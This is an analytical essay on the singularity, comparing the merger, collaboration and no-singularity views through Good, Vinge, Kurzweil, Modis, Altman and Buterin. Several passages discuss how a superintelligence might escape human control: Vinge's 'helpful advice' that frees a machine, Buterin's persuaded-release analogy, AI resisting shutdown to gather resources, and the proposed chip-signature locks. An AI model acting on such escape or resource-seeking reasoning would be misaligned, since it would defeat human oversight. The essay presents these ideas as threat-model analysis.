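# Will people merge with AI, work beside it for good, or neither? The singularity as a union of human and machine intelligence

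## What the singularity is and what might become of people

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which intelligence grows so fast that nobody can predict life afterwards from life before. Writers usually attribute it to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. This would lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. People who expect this disagree about what would become of humans, and some doubt that humans and machines would remain separate.

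The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers from the London think tank Sapience Project, found that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century includes superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration means that some quantity grows at a rising rate, and authors have chosen intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output as that quantity. Discontinuity means a break in history, an image Eden traces to black holes. An observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon,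 and a person living before the singularity would know as little about what comes after it.

### Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the classic statement of the loop. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that Good broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War and helped build and program some of the first electrical computers.

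Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it. It should therefore be able to design a machine better than itself, and that machine should be able to design a better one still. Human intelligence would soon be far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

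Good's argument implies that machine intelligence will increase, but not how fast. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself and every design takes equally long, capability grows exponentially. If the more capable machines also work faster, it grows even faster than that. But if improvements become harder to find and the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 percent above its starting point, even if the process continues forever. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises do not rule out this slower case.

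Barrat points out that people who quote the passage tend to leave out two things. The first is the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to Barrat, Good saw people beset by war, pollution and the nuclear arms race and thought that only better thinking could save them. The second is a condition on the "last invention" line, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which suggests that Good did not expect people to work out how to control it themselves.

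Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first one before 2000. Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

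### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, combined Good's loop with von Neumann's word. His list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, identifies a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his first attempt in print. He presented the full essay ten years later at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, that a NASA research centre cosponsored. The original text is in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), among papers on Mars exploration, robots and space propulsion.

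Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. Enthusiasts had already been promising AI within thirty years for three decades, so he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

October 2026 falls inside that window. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set, QbitAI reported that month in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people solve completely, the best score was 0.50 percent at the release in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation (September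 2026) reported in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent on one with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. Good's definition requires a machine to outdo people at every intellectual activity, and these tests cover a small part of that.

Vinge did not think that AI was the only way to get there. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

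- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the route through "awake" computers leads to a mind with no people in it. Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA. Most writers now use the term for any technology that raises human intelligence instead of building a separate artificial one. Vinge applied it broadly, counting every improvement in people's access to information as a small gain over natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written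 intelligence test of the day. His mostly modest suggestions for research included allowing teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments and developing decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it. He thought the internet, as a tool combining human and machine effort, was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else.

Vinge expected IA to be much easier to achieve than AI. He reasoned that the human brain has already solved the hardest development problems, so building on it ought to be simpler than first finding out what people are and then constructing machines that are all of that. His argument looks weaker now than it did in 1993, because the systems behind the scores above learn from data, and their builders did not first need a theory of the human mind.

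Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer because it lets people take part in the change, but he ended up unable to say that it was. Amplifying individuals could create what one of his early readers called a rather sinister elite. Millions of years of evolution also incline people to treat competition as deadly, whereas a creature built from scratch might be gentler.

Vinge also distinguished between two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" would be a humanlike mind running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind run at enormous speed, which might never reach a human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. Given enough time, a person could presumably follow the reasoning of a weakly superhuman partner, but extra time might not help with a strongly superhuman one.

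### One word for two opposite futures

Eden argues that much of the dispute over the singularity comes from using one word for two scenarios. In the singularity of artificial superintelligence, software minds surpass people and may become one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the singularity of posthuman superintelligence, people combine their biology with technology, become superintelligent themselves, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden calls the two diametrically opposed and complains that the press and even respected magazines confuse them. Both could still happen, and Eden describes a race between them, using the philosopher David Pearce's question "Will our successors be our descendants?" to ask who will win.

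The distinction is useful, but its labels of threat and promise fit the views of the subject's founders badly. Good thought that people would not survive without artificial superintelligence, and Vinge had misgivings about IA. Eden himself gives another reason for caution, since he regards indifference as the real danger, rather than the malevolence of film robots. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, without any ill will towards pigs, and Eden expects a wide gap in intelligence to have similar effects whether the superior party is artificial or posthuman. An enhanced elite could care as little about everyone else as a machine could. Eden's distinction therefore identifies who would become superintelligent but leaves open what would happen to those who did not.

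### Four answers about people

The merger thesis is that human and machine intelligence will become one system, so that people share in the growth. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, dates the singularity to 2045. Vinge expressed the hope behind the thesis. If people could shape the singularity as they wished, he thought, they would want to become their own successors and to let the memory of their roots temper any injustice that followed. He hoped that those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly.

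Advocates of lasting collaboration expect people and AI to remain separate partners, with people always having a necessary part. Some are making a forecast and others a demand. The AI researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, for instance, want people and AI to improve AI together, which they call co-improvement. The forecast holds only if people can contribute something that a stronger AI lacks, but people might demand a part even where the work would go faster without them. Measurements of how well people and AI perform together can therefore refute the forecast, but they cannot decide whether the demand is a good one.

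Others think people will neither merge with AI nor keep working beside it. Good had already implied this when he described human intelligence being left far behind, and Vinge put it more harshly. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He also saw no reliable way to control it. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Vinge thought human extinction was possible. Well before that, he expected automation to take over higher-level jobs and leave the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite.

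Finally, there may be no singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that the idea relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, a point that Good's argument left open. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, but holds that on a cosmic scale the step would matter no more than earlier leaps in complexity. Even Vinge described how his prediction could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in chips would level off before anything "woke up". In 2007 he gave a talk on the possibility that the singularity does not happen. Without a singularity, people might well go on working with AI indefinitely.

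### What "merging" can mean

People who argue about merging with AI often mean different things by it. In the loosest sense, merging by use, people come to depend on outside AI for much of their thinking. For example, a driver who has followed satellite navigation for years may no longer be able to cross her own city without it. A good part of her way-finding now happens outside her head, although nothing has entered her body and the software would run just as well if she sold the car.

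Neural merging requires a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain directly to a computer and reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. The nearest thing in ordinary life is probably the cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical pulses on the hearing nerve so that a deaf person can follow a conversation. Advocates of neural merging want a far more ambitious link that carries thought between a person and an AI. Vinge thought even a slow link could be useful early on, by helping stroke patients who would otherwise have to pick their words from menus. He considered it vastly harder to add a fast connection to the brain's existing pathways.

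Uploading means copying or moving a mind from a brain to a computer. It can be compared to transferring photographs, messages and settings to a new phone. The new phone then works like the old one, but the old phone still has everything in it. Similarly, if a person survived having their mind copied, they might well say that they had not moved to the computer.

Much of the dispute depends on which of these someone means. A writer who claims that people are already merging with AI can point to the driver, while a critic who replies that no implant carries thoughts to an AI and back is talking about neural merging. They may both be right. The merger thesis, however, requires more than a connection, because people are supposed to share in the growth of machine intelligence. The driver shares in it only by reading a screen at human speed, for as long as she has the device. A brain implant might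 speed up the exchange, though by how much is uncertain. An uploaded mind would run on the same kind of hardware as the AI and could in principle grow along with it, but the upload might be a copy, leaving the original person with no share in that growth.

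## Kurzweil's case that people will merge with AI

Ray Kurzweil came to forecasting through inventing. He thought that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so around 1980 he began collecting figures on how fast technologies improve. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) turn those figures into the best-known argument for the merger thesis. It has five steps:

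1. Information technologies improve exponentially. The computing power that a dollar buys multiplies year after year, and Kurzweil expects the same of any technology that handles information.
2. AI reaches human level by 2029, meaning that a computer can do anything a person can. Kurzweil first gave this date in 1999 and kept to it in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024).
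3. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and planning, can be extended. Kurzweil describes it as some 300 million pattern recognizers stacked in a hierarchy. Low ones detect the strokes of a letter, and higher ones detect letters, words and eventually irony. Since he thinks they all work in much the same way, further levels could run on a computer.
4. In the 2030s, devices the size of blood cells travel into the brain and link the neocortex to computers in the cloud. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), Kurzweil compared this to the last time the neocortex grew, when *Homo sapiens* evolved.
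5. By 2045 human intelligence has grown a millionfold, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, a report on his 2024 interview with the *Guardian*. The skull limits the size of a brain but not the size of the cloud, so nearly all the growth happens outside the head.

If AI reaches human level on schedule but the devices needed for merging never arrive, people will be left behind, as Good expected. Even on Kurzweil's dates, AI would match people sixteen years before they had fully merged with it, which raises a separate safety problem.

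### Computers as an extension of people

Kurzweil sees computers as extensions of people rather than competitors. In the 2013 interview he called computers and smartphones "brain extenders", because people have always built tools to make up for their limitations. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, gives the example of driving directions, which a device in the brain could provide as a phone does now, but without the typing. TWiT's *Beyond AGI* reports that when the podcast's Paris Martineau asked him about mass unemployment, he replied that AI would not replace people, because merging with it would make everybody a lot smarter.

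However, a tool that extends one person's abilities can take work from another. Translation software, for example, helps a tourist who would otherwise have hired an interpreter. Kurzweil partly concedes this, since he said on the same podcast that everyone would need some kind of stipend.

Kurzweil (2001) also argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that civilisation would "remain human" even when most of its intelligence was not biological, because technology continues biological evolution and machine intelligence would derive from the design of the human brain. But this could be true even if no living person were connected to the machines. He wrote that people who stayed unenhanced would experience superhuman intelligences as "transcendent servants", and that looking after these people would take up only a trivial part of the available intellectual power. They would be well cared for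 but would not share in the growth of intelligence.

Even in people who did connect, the brain would supply a shrinking share of their intelligence. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil said the non-biological portion of human intelligence would come to predominate. If the total grows a millionfold while the brain stays as it is, the brain supplies one millionth of it. Kurzweil believes the result would still be the same person.

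### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's essay of 2001 gives a mathematical model of the first step, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, derives it more cleanly. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

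V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is an exponential:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

An exponential has a constant doubling time, but Kurzweil's data did not. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. To account for this he added N, the resources that people spend on computation, which also grow exponentially:

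N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating it gives a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The essay of 2001 had claimed this result too, but its printed formula reduces to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If discoveries get harder to make, knowledge might grow at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power. W would then rise with the square of time, far more slowly than any exponential. In the appendix, Kurzweil examines the opposite case, in which dW/dt is proportional to W raised to a power above one. Knowledge then becomes infinite at a finite date, a result he rejects because matter and energy appear to be finite. He does not examine powers below one.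 He considers his assumptions conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects, and the twentieth-century data do fit the faster curve. However, that fit does not establish that spending and discovery will continue at the same pace.

### What a millionfold gain requires

If the devices begin to work in 2030, fifteen years remain until 2045. A millionfold gain by then requires growth by a factor of about 2.5 every year (1,000,000^(1/15)). Doubling every year would yield a gain of only about 33,000-fold.

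Kurzweil's own figures provide a check on whether computing grows that fast. He told Science Friday that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion at the latest count, 81 years later. That is an increase of about 19 quadrillion times (he said 75 quadrillion), or average growth by a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century data in 2005 keeps getting steeper, so it predicts much faster growth from 2030 to 2045.

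| Trend | Growth per year | Gain in 15 years | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar since 1939, from Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 1.6 times | about 1,000 | about 30 |
| Doubling every year | 2 times | about 33,000 | about 20 |
| Kurzweil's fitted curve, from 2030 | 2.3 rising to 2.7 times | about 860,000 | about 15 |
| Required for 2045 | 2.5 times | 1,000,000 | 15 |

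The millionfold gain therefore follows from double exponential growth, but not from anything slower. Yet in the 2024 interview Kurzweil described his chart as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which would mean ordinary exponential growth. In 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upwards. The recent data also fall behind the fitted curve, which reaches 135 billion calculations per second per dollar in about 2017. Actual machines reached that level three to seven years later, depending on the exact year of his latest figure.

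The chart is even less relevant to Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI. In the same interview he estimated that matching a person takes about a trillion (10¹²) calculations per second. At his price, that much computing cost less than ten dollars in 2024. His earlier estimates were much higher, at 10¹⁶ calculations per second for imitating what each brain region does and 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail. If a trillion is enough, the hardware was ready years ago and the date depends on software. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient.

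### Do the curves flatten?

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* when it came out. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects that natural growth is never exponential for long. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while grass is plentiful and slow down as it runs out. The standard description is the logistic equation, in which growth depends both on the size already reached, X, and on the room left below a ceiling, M:

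dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the term in brackets is close to one and the curve looks exponential. Later it bends into an S. Modis calculates that the S-curve and the exponential are 15 percent apart once X has reached about 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves room for only a sevenfold increase. From American oil production, transistor counts and world population, he estimates that the remaining growth is fourteenfold at most, which would rule out a millionfold gain.

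That limit applies only if the bend is close. A quantity at a billionth of its ceiling also appears to grow exponentially, and it can still grow a billionfold. Modis tries to show that the bend is close by arguing that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can have a serious impact on society, just as a small seedling is easily trampled. Computers are a counterexample, since they had transformed offices and banks by 1990 and computing power per dollar has grown more than a thousandfold since then.

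Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when progress in the old one slows. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the overall trend continued through all five. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that a technology nearing its limits creates pressure to find a successor, as happened when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. He expects three-dimensional chips to come next and physical limits to matter only towards the end of this century.

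Modis answers that the succession of curves flattens too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, Italy built its railways in three waves, and both series ended. He is right that a chain of S-curves can form a larger S-curve, but neither he nor Kurzweil can tell from the early part of a curve how high its ceiling will be. When Modis fits a logistic curve to world population since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, give or take 75 percent, although twentieth-century figures alone show growth already slowing towards a far lower ceiling. His forecast for chips was too low. He expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold from their level in about 2012, when Intel's Poulson processor had 3.1 billion. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop processor from 2021, has 57 billion.

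The S-curve objection shows that the growth must end, but not that it will end before 2045. It also means that the present has no special status. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" where an exponential suddenly shoots up, but Modis points out that the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. Similarly, Kevin Kelly argues on his blog The Technium that Kurzweil's charts of historical milestones, which have two logarithmic axes, will always make take-off seem to be "just about now", whenever someone draws them.

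### From computing prices to brain interfaces

Even if computing power keeps growing as Kurzweil expects, a merger also needs an interface that can carry signals in and out of living brain tissue without harming it. More computing power per dollar solves only part of that problem.

Kurzweil's model relies on a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers design the next computers sooner. Much of the work on an implant is outside that loop. Suppose a new generation takes one year to design and seven years to test in animals and patients. Even if infinitely fast computers eliminated the design time, the cycle would still take seven years. Simulation could shorten the testing too, as Kurzweil expects, but doctors would still have to wait several years to see how a brain reacts to a foreign object.

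He accepts that his law has limits. In 2010 he wrote that it does not apply to razors, because they are not an information technology. He thinks medicine has become one, and a Fortune profile quotes him as saying that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology". His favourite evidence is the human genome project. After seven years it had finished 1 percent of the work and critics called it hopeless, but seven more annual doublings brought it to 100 percent. The example is impressive, but reading a genome faster does not make it equally fast to change a living body, because sequencing is done by a machine on a sample that nobody has to keep alive.

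Information technologies also improve at different speeds. One of Kurzweil's own examples is Cooper's law, under which the capacity of a given amount of radio spectrum doubles every thirty months, a 64-fold gain in fifteen years. An interface is a communication technology, so its progress might resemble radio's more than processors', or it might follow neither.

If the cloud grew a millionfold but people's link to it hardly improved, they would gain something, but much less than Kurzweil promises. The answers might be far better, but people would still take them in at human speed, as a driver does when she reads a navigation screen.

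### How his predictions have fared

Kurzweil has put dates on his predictions for decades, so other people can check them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s, he described the world of 2009 in detail. He later counted 147 predictions and graded 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups together make up the 86 percent success rate that his admirers often repeat.

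Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied forecasts about AI, asked volunteers to grade the same material. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided it into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent as true or weakly true and 46 percent as false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, rating 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

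Part of the gap comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery by 2009, and counted this as true because people carried music players in their pockets or wore them as pins. He also counted some late arrivals as essentially correct because he had made his forecasts by decade. Armstrong's percentages also have a weakness, because they give easy and hard predictions equal weight. For example, one volunteer marked as false the forecast of intelligent roads for long-distance travel, and marked as true the next forecast, that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

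Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, and the results were worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12 percent as true, 12 percent as weakly true, 10 percent as undecided, 15 percent as weakly false and 52 percent as false.

Armstrong's totals combine forecasts about AI with those about the body and brain, but the individual forecasts suggest a difference. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. In 2001 he wrote that computers would learn to read by themselves in the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This fairly describes how companies now train language models, though he was a few years early. In 1999 most experts thought his date of 2029 for human-level AI was far too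 soon. By his account, their average guess was a hundred years. His date no longer looks extreme after the test results of 2026.

His forecasts about the senses and the body have done worse. He expected that by 2019 fully convincing artificial touch would be widely available, and that phone calls would include three-dimensional images so lifelike that a caller might seem to be in the room. All the volunteers who graded these two predictions marked them false. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post concluded that, across the whole record, Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Even in software he has misjudged what people would choose to use. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* cites his forecast that most writing would be by dictation by 2009. The merger also depends on choice. When people say they would refuse a brain interface, Kurzweil replies that they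 once thought the same about phones, although using a phone doesn't require a device in the brain.

The devices in the fourth step of his argument belong to the weaker part of this record. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that robots the size of blood cells would be viable by 2030 and that a prominent use would be scanning the brain from inside. Nobody has yet put a working one in a human brain. In 2026 Kurzweil took a role at Subsense, a company developing a brain interface.

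## The case for merging as protection against superhuman AI

Kurzweil sees merging with AI as the next step in a long history of tools. Other advocates recommend it mainly out of fear. They expect someone to build superhuman AI regardless of what others do, and they think people would be safer merging with it than remaining separate.

### Altman's argument from conflict

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, made this case in a short blog post in 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, reported that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year when humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. His own argument has four steps:

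1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is smarter than they are. Altman thinks scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them.
2. If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict. In this case both want to be the dominant species.
3. A single team whose members all care about each other's well-being would avoid the conflict.
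4. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario".

Otherwise, he wrote, people would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.

The second step depends on AI seeking dominance, which Altman does not explain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, gives the usual explanation in *My techno-optimism* (2023). An AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is in no danger of being switched off. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could therefore compete with people for land and electricity, and might treat them as a threat. This makes the conflict more plausible, provided the AI pursues its goal without regard for what happens to people.

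The third step is harder to fix. Altman wrote that a merge could mean plugging electrodes into our brains or all becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". But friends still have separate goals, and two friends who apply for the same job are rivals. If the chatbot really cares about its friend, there is no conflict, but then people are safe because the AI is benevolent, and they don't need to merge with it. If it only appears to care, the friendship makes the person easier to exploit.

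Electrodes don't solve this either, because two parties with opposed aims can exchange signals indefinitely. The premise that humans and AI will come into conflict supports a merger only if the person and the AI end up with one set of goals, and Altman does not say how that would happen.

A complete union would have a different drawback. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), a commentary on Altman's "one team", notes that mergers in science fiction often leave fewer beings than before, as in Greg Egan's story "Closer", where two lovers swap bodies and eventually fuse into a single digital entity. Such a union would end any conflict between them, but there would no longer be two people to care about each other.

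### Musk's argument from speed

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces because he worries that people will be too slow to keep up with AI unless they have a faster connection to computers. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the company's first patient, that Musk thinks humans and machines will become one. The patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and uses his implant to move a cursor.

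Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, came to a similar view in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, and later of a thousand-person one. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way for people to keep up with what these systems will produce. He doubts this requires surgery. Earphones that pick up brain signals might be enough, or even a better user interface, since writing changed how people think without an implant.

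But a faster connection removes only part of the delay. Suppose an AI needs a decision from a person, who spends five seconds exchanging messages with it and one second making up her mind. If an implant cut the five seconds to almost nothing, she would answer in about one second instead of six. Improving the implant further wouldn't shorten that last second, because she spends it thinking. Buterin imagines an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people. During that second, it could do the equivalent of about 17 minutes of human thought.

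To keep up with such an AI, people would have to think faster as well as communicate faster. That requires something like Kurzweil's extended neocortex, or uploading.

### Buterin's argument by elimination

Buterin's argument is more careful than Altman's or Musk's because he compares merging to the other ways of living with superintelligence and explains why he thinks those alternatives would fail.

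Some people who worry about AI want a single multinational consortium to build it. Buterin thinks such a body would become a minimal world government, and he fears its power could be permanent. Past tyrants could not watch everyone, and they depended on soldiers who might refuse an order. With AI surveillance and robot soldiers, even a five-person board might control a whole country, and its opponents would have nowhere to regroup.

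Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer a single group to have advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or a ten-year delay for everybody. The majority chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. The respondents weren't a representative sample of the public, but the results suggest that a consortium would struggle to win trust even among people who follow technology.

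Opponents of central control want many companies to build AIs of similar strength, so that none can dominate. Buterin has spent years trying to keep power dispersed on Ethereum and found that this takes deliberate effort. For example, Prysm, the most popular program for running the network, fell from a share of over 70 percent to under 45 percent because people worked to reduce it. He expects a balance among AIs to be even less stable, since the strongest system might improve itself and pull ahead.

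People might also try to stay in command of machines far more intelligent than themselves, as the starship crews do in *Star Trek*. Buterin thinks this could not last, because societies that insisted on human command would lose out to those that did not. The machines might also persuade people to free them. By analogy, he suspects that an adult who was legally the slave of an eight-year-old could persuade the child to sign a release.

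Friendly machines could still give people a comfortable life. When Buterin asked for depictions of a future with superintelligence that people would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run a rich and peaceful civilisation. That future did not satisfy Buterin, because the humans are more or less pets of the Minds, which make all the important decisions.

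Buterin prefers that people grow along with AI through ever closer feedback. This would begin with ordinary software. For instance, an artist and an AI might take turns improving a picture, instead of the artist typing one request and waiting for the result. Brain-computer interfaces would later shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and biological enhancement and mind uploading might follow. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes the goal as building "mecha suits for the human mind" rather than a new form of life that sustains itself. A mecha suit is a giant science-fiction robot controlled by a human pilot.

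Buterin thinks this would be safer as well as more appealing. If people give feedback at each step of a decision, they have less reason to hand the overall planning to the AI, so the AI is less likely to do something nobody wanted. He adds that developers would find his plan easier to accept than a demand to stop, because it gives them something to build.

An argument by elimination works only if the rejected options fail and the remaining one does not fail for the same reasons. Buterin himself wonders whether an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing a few companies. He doubts that any ban could last, because only a very powerful world government could stop every small group with a few processors. People who merge with AI would have to survive competition from those groups too.

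### The years before a merger

Kurzweil predicts a full merger sixteen years after human-level AI. In between, people would live alongside AI at or above their own level without the protection of a full merger. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who proposed uploading as a way to keep up with AI, also expected human-level AI to come first.

Buterin considers lack of time the most compelling objection to his plan. His critics said that it might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI could arrive within three years and superintelligence three years later. He replied that governments could gain time in two ways.

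He would start by making people legally liable for the damage their AI does. Liability would fall mainly on users, since they decide what to do with the AI and would therefore prefer tools that follow their intentions. Because many users could not pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold developers and the companies that offer AI as a service liable. He also suggests including the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks into, which would encourage them to secure it.

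If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would be built to run only with new signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so no government could exempt its own army.

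A pause of one or two years is much shorter than sixteen years. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency, but urgency would barely shorten the testing of brain implants. He also admits both measures are stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

The lock would bring back some of the central control that Buterin wants to avoid. Any one of the three bodies could stop industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. This is still less dangerous than a monopoly, since none of them could use its veto to gain a head start.

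Advocates might answer that people need not wait for a complete merger, because simple links would come earlier and AI could help design better ones. That would probably narrow the gap. But a link that only lets someone control a cursor would offer little protection against a superintelligence, and the AI helping with the design would have to be trustworthy before merging had made anyone safer.

### AI that nobody merges with

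Many companies and governments run many AIs, so a single merger might not prevent the conflict Altman fears, although he makes it sound as if it would by writing about people and AI as two species. If a billion people merged with their AIs and one laboratory kept a superintelligence running separately, that system could still come into conflict with everyone else. Altman seems to recognise part of the problem, since he wrote that a merge would need worldwide coordination.

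Merged people would then have to hold their own against AIs with no human part. Moravec doubted that they could, arguing that uploaded minds would be weaker than minds designed for computers unless they changed so much that they were no longer recognisably human. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thought the brain's share of a hybrid mind could become so small that the whole would hardly differ from a pure AI. Kurzweil himself once conceded that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades.

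Buterin's objection to *Star Trek* also applies to merging. If societies that let humans accept a secondary role outperform those that insist on human command, then a merged system that keeps consulting its human part should lose to one that doesn't. People would face pressure to leave more and more to the machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has speculated that people who handed their skills over to outside modules could outcompete those who refused, even if the modules changed their values.

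One reply is that an extension built on the same plan as the brain, and joined to it gradually, might add intelligence without displacing the person. Nobody knows whether it could also compete with systems not limited to that design. Buterin's other work suggests a more practical reply, that merged people need not be as strong as every rival if defence is easier than attack. He wants better computer security, faster vaccines and better ways to check information, so that an AI would find it harder to hack, infect or deceive its way to power. These defences would help whether or not anyone merged.

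### Who would have the power

Enhanced people could also be dangerous. Greater intelligence makes it easier to solve problems, but also to invent weapons, and it does not make anyone kinder. A violent person with the abilities of a superintelligence could be as dangerous as the AI that merging was meant to guard against. The philosopher Ingmar Persson has argued that as technology gives people more power to do harm, they should also use technology to improve their motives.

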